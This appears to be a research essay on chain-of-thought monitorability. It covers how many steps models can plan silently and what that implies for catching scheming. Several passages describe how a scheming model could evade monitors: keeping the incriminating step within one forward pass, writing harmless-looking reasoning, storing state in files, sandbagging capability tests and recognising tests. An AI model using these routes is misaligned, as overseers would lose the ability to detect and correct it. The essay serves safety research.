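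Korbak and colleagues also distinguish a model's need to write down its reasoning from its propensity to do so. Models often write down thoughts they didn't need to write, and monitors have caught some misbehavior because a model wrote a phrase like "Let's hack." This propensity can disappear if training rewards shorter reasoning or if the model detects that someone is reading, whereas the need lasts as long as the limit that causes it. They say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each.

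Some direct evidence that models sometimes need the chain of thought comes from Emmons and colleagues. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they found that it becomes a necessary part of the computation on tasks that are difficult enough, which forces models to reveal their reasoning.

### How far models can plan in one pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many planning steps a model can take before it writes its first token. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a center. The prompt lists the links in random order, then names the center and the far end of one branch. The model must immediately name the first node on that branch.

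Every branch looks the same from the center, so the model has to connect the two ends. The most direct method is to start at the far end and trace the links back, which takes as many steps as the branch has links. With *k* branches, a model that guesses is right 1/*k* of the time, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result. Each model trained on branches of a single length and got feedback only on the final answer, so it couldn't learn the method on short branches and then extend it to longer ones.

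| Model | Preparation | Longest branch solved better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The failures were abrupt. Qwen 2.5 32B was nearly perfect on branches with four links and no better than chance on branches with five. After fine-tuning, models thousands of times larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, managed only one or two more steps than it did.

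Models that wrote out the steps learned to solve 20-link branches after only 20 training updates. That contrast is good evidence for the necessity argument, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret it.

However, the layer count doesn't seem to have limited these models. The small transformer still didn't get past three steps when given 16 or 32 layers. Models trained only on five-link branches could then handle up to eight links, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight links never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs.

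The main obstacle was therefore discovering the method. Once training had taught it, the layers could carry out a longer plan, so better training could raise the limit without adding layers.

In principle, a transformer doesn't even need one layer per link. It could join neighboring links in parallel, so that after one round it has computed where every pair of links leads, after two rounds every group of four, and after four rounds a whole branch of 16. So the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to how many must happen in order. Some problems have no known shortcut like this, such as repeatedly applying a scrambling function to its own output. Nobody has shown which type of problem a plan against an overseer would resemble.

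The results for the largest models are also less certain than those for the small ones. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples per setting, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer, and could not fine-tune GPT-5.4. They doubt that more data would help much, because the open models failed even with thousands of examples.

### Tasks measured in human time

Graph puzzles have a known number of steps, but they reveal little about how much useful work a model can do silently. Researchers estimate this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fit a curve such as

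probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *s* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) applied the method to math problems that models had to answer at once, without a chain of thought (CoT). Greenblatt calls this kind of opaque reasoning a key risk factor for scheming. For the human times, the model Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical participant in the AIME math contest would take.

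Gould and colleagues extended the approach in June 2026 with *Think Fast*, a suite of more than 30 tests that also covers logic puzzles, programming, hidden messages and sabotage detection. They estimated a horizon of 3.0 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

Across 35 open models, doubling the horizon was associated with 1.3 times as many layers, or 4.2 times as many parameters. Taken literally, the first figure means that a model with twice as many layers would have about six times the horizon. But deeper models are usually also larger, so the fit can't isolate the effect of extra layers, and in the star-graph experiment extra layers had no effect.

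The suite turned out to be too easy for GPT-6 Astra. When researchers ran it in September 2026, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests. With so few failures on long tasks, the curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% depends heavily on how one treats the missing evidence:

| Method | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer tests as scored | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
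| Ten imaginary tests added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Tests with near-perfect scores left out | 9 minutes | – |

The researchers thought 15 to 40 minutes was most likely. Critics objected that the imaginary failures largely determine the answer. Astra's success declined so slowly with task length that it might solve about half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter problems, such as sudoku, so a suite with longer tasks would probably include some it always fails.

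I think the critics are more convincing if the aim is a precise number, because no data constrain the upper end. A lower bound of around eight minutes is easier to defend, though it is an average over very uneven abilities. The horizon on individual tests ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions whether it was committing sabotage.

The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes on math, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes OpenAI's system card for the model. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate.

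The raw scores avoid the problem of fitting a curve:

| Test, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Open-ended problems in scheming strategy | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra made no mistakes on the lookups, even when it had to follow ten in a row. It also improved on most of the other tests, though contamination could again explain some of the gains.

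None of these figures measures serial depth. A person may need 20 minutes for a problem that a transformer can solve in parallel or from memory. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition math by 12 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, filler tokens allow more parallel computation but don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, so depth was probably not the only limit on the score.

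### Hidden ability can grow while depth stands still

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text. The team, which included Korbak and Pachocki, measured it indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and by its controllability, meaning how well it can shape its written reasoning on request.

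Lower perplexity in the base model (the model before further training) and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the measures of unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

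The perplexity result matters most here because developers can lower perplexity without adding layers, for example by using more parameters and training text, as DeepSeek did between V3 and V4-Pro. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

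A plausible reason is that much human text gives results without the steps that produced them. To predict the next line of a proof or the output of a program, a model has to do some of the omitted reasoning internally, and doing more of it improves the predictions.

A model can do more with the same number of layers by recalling a result that it once had to derive, or by learning a parallel shortcut like the one for joining links. It can also make better use of layers that previously did little, such as those in the upper half of Llama 3.1 405B.

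These causes are hard to separate from outside, and nothing OpenAI has published settles the matter for Astra. By Gould and colleagues' fit, a rise from 3 minutes to 19 corresponds to twice as many layers or 44 times as many parameters. Doubling the depth would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or to training directly on the chain of thought. The decline was larger than earlier trends suggested, which the post gives as a reason to doubt that general ability explains all of it.

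An industry cap on serial depth would restrict long hidden chains of reasoning but wouldn't stop a model from doing more with each step. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Given OpenAI's own finding, perplexity would also give some warning of growing hidden ability, though it can't reveal whether a model passes vectors from token to token.

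### Whether the written part gives the plan away

Even if a model has to write down part of its reasoning, that part may look innocent. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the chain of thought to a revolutionary's notebook that the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still write down train times and prices, and leave out what they are for.

To plant a flaw in a company's login system, a model would need to reason in writing about how the system works, which could take several pages, but an honest programmer would need to do the same. If the only incriminating step is choosing which check to omit, that choice may be short enough to fit into one forward pass, so it need not appear in the chain of thought that a monitor reads.

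OpenAI's system card is more optimistic. It reports that Astra seems unable to hide reasoning it depends on inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. The finding is reassuring about secret codes, but the inference is weaker, because a scheming model doesn't need a code if the reasoning it writes down is both useful and harmless.

Written reasoning could also become harder to read. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, Astra's system card reported that the model followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 61% of the time when the chain was around 1,000 tokens long, up from 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. Following such instructions is not deception, but a model would need similar control over its chain of thought to deceive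 a monitor.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI track these properties in tests of unreleased models. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### How much hidden reasoning a scheme needs

Suppose that a plan takes *n* steps that must happen in order, and that a model can do *s* of them in one pass. It then has to pass results through written text at least

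*n* / *s* − 1

times, rounded up. With *n* = 1,000 and *s* = 8, the most steps that Xu and colleagues report, there are 124 such handovers. If a model twice as deep could do twice as many steps per pass, there would still be 62. Depth would have to grow more than a hundredfold before the whole plan could stay hidden, and at the rates in the previous section that would take over 20 years without loops or feedback. On this reading, the slow growth of depth is valuable protection against long, original deliberation.

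A five-step plan has no handovers, so the same arithmetic offers no protection against a short scheme. A scheme can be short at the moment of action for two reasons.

The model may have learned the strategy in training. The star-graph models couldn't find a six-step method by themselves but could carry one out after learning it on an easier problem. Similarly, a model that never works out from first principles that it should behave well during tests might still learn this rule from rewards or from the many texts about AI systems that deceive their testers. It would then need to do little more than recognize a test to apply the rule.

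A model can also spread a scheme over many tokens. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens can consider 10,000 times whether this is a good moment to act, once in each forward pass. These passes don't need to form one long chain, because the agent can reach the same short conclusion afresh each time from the same learned goals and visible situation.

An agent's environment can also store results. If an agent changes a file early in a task, it can build on that change hours later without writing down why it made it. A monitor can see the change but may have to judge it without a stated motive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

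People who discussed the Astra estimate disagreed about how worrying it was. Some argued that a few minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough to ask whether one wants to escape and to find a harmless-looking first move. Others thought that even an hour was too little to plan a real escape or get past competent monitors. Both can be right, because the first group was thinking of an opportunistic act rather than the complicated campaign the second group had in mind.

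Opportunistic harm also becomes more serious as companies give agents more authority. An agent that controls a payment system can send money to the wrong account without a long plan. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that people routinely trust with high-stakes tasks.

### Testing what a model can do silently

A developer who relies on the chain of thought therefore has to measure more than depth. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, needs evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. That means testing dangerous abilities with written reasoning turned off. The tests should include strategies the model could have learned in advance, because a test of only original planning would miss them.

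A scheming model might deliberately do badly on such tests, and OpenAI concedes in its system card that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so covertly. A model can't change its layer count by underperforming, so the count remains useful as an upper limit on the length of a hidden chain of reasoning.

Developers may also be able to train models to write down their reasoning more often. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it. However, the method works on a model's propensity to write down its reasoning, so a model that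 can complete a harmful task within one pass would still be able to do so without writing about it.
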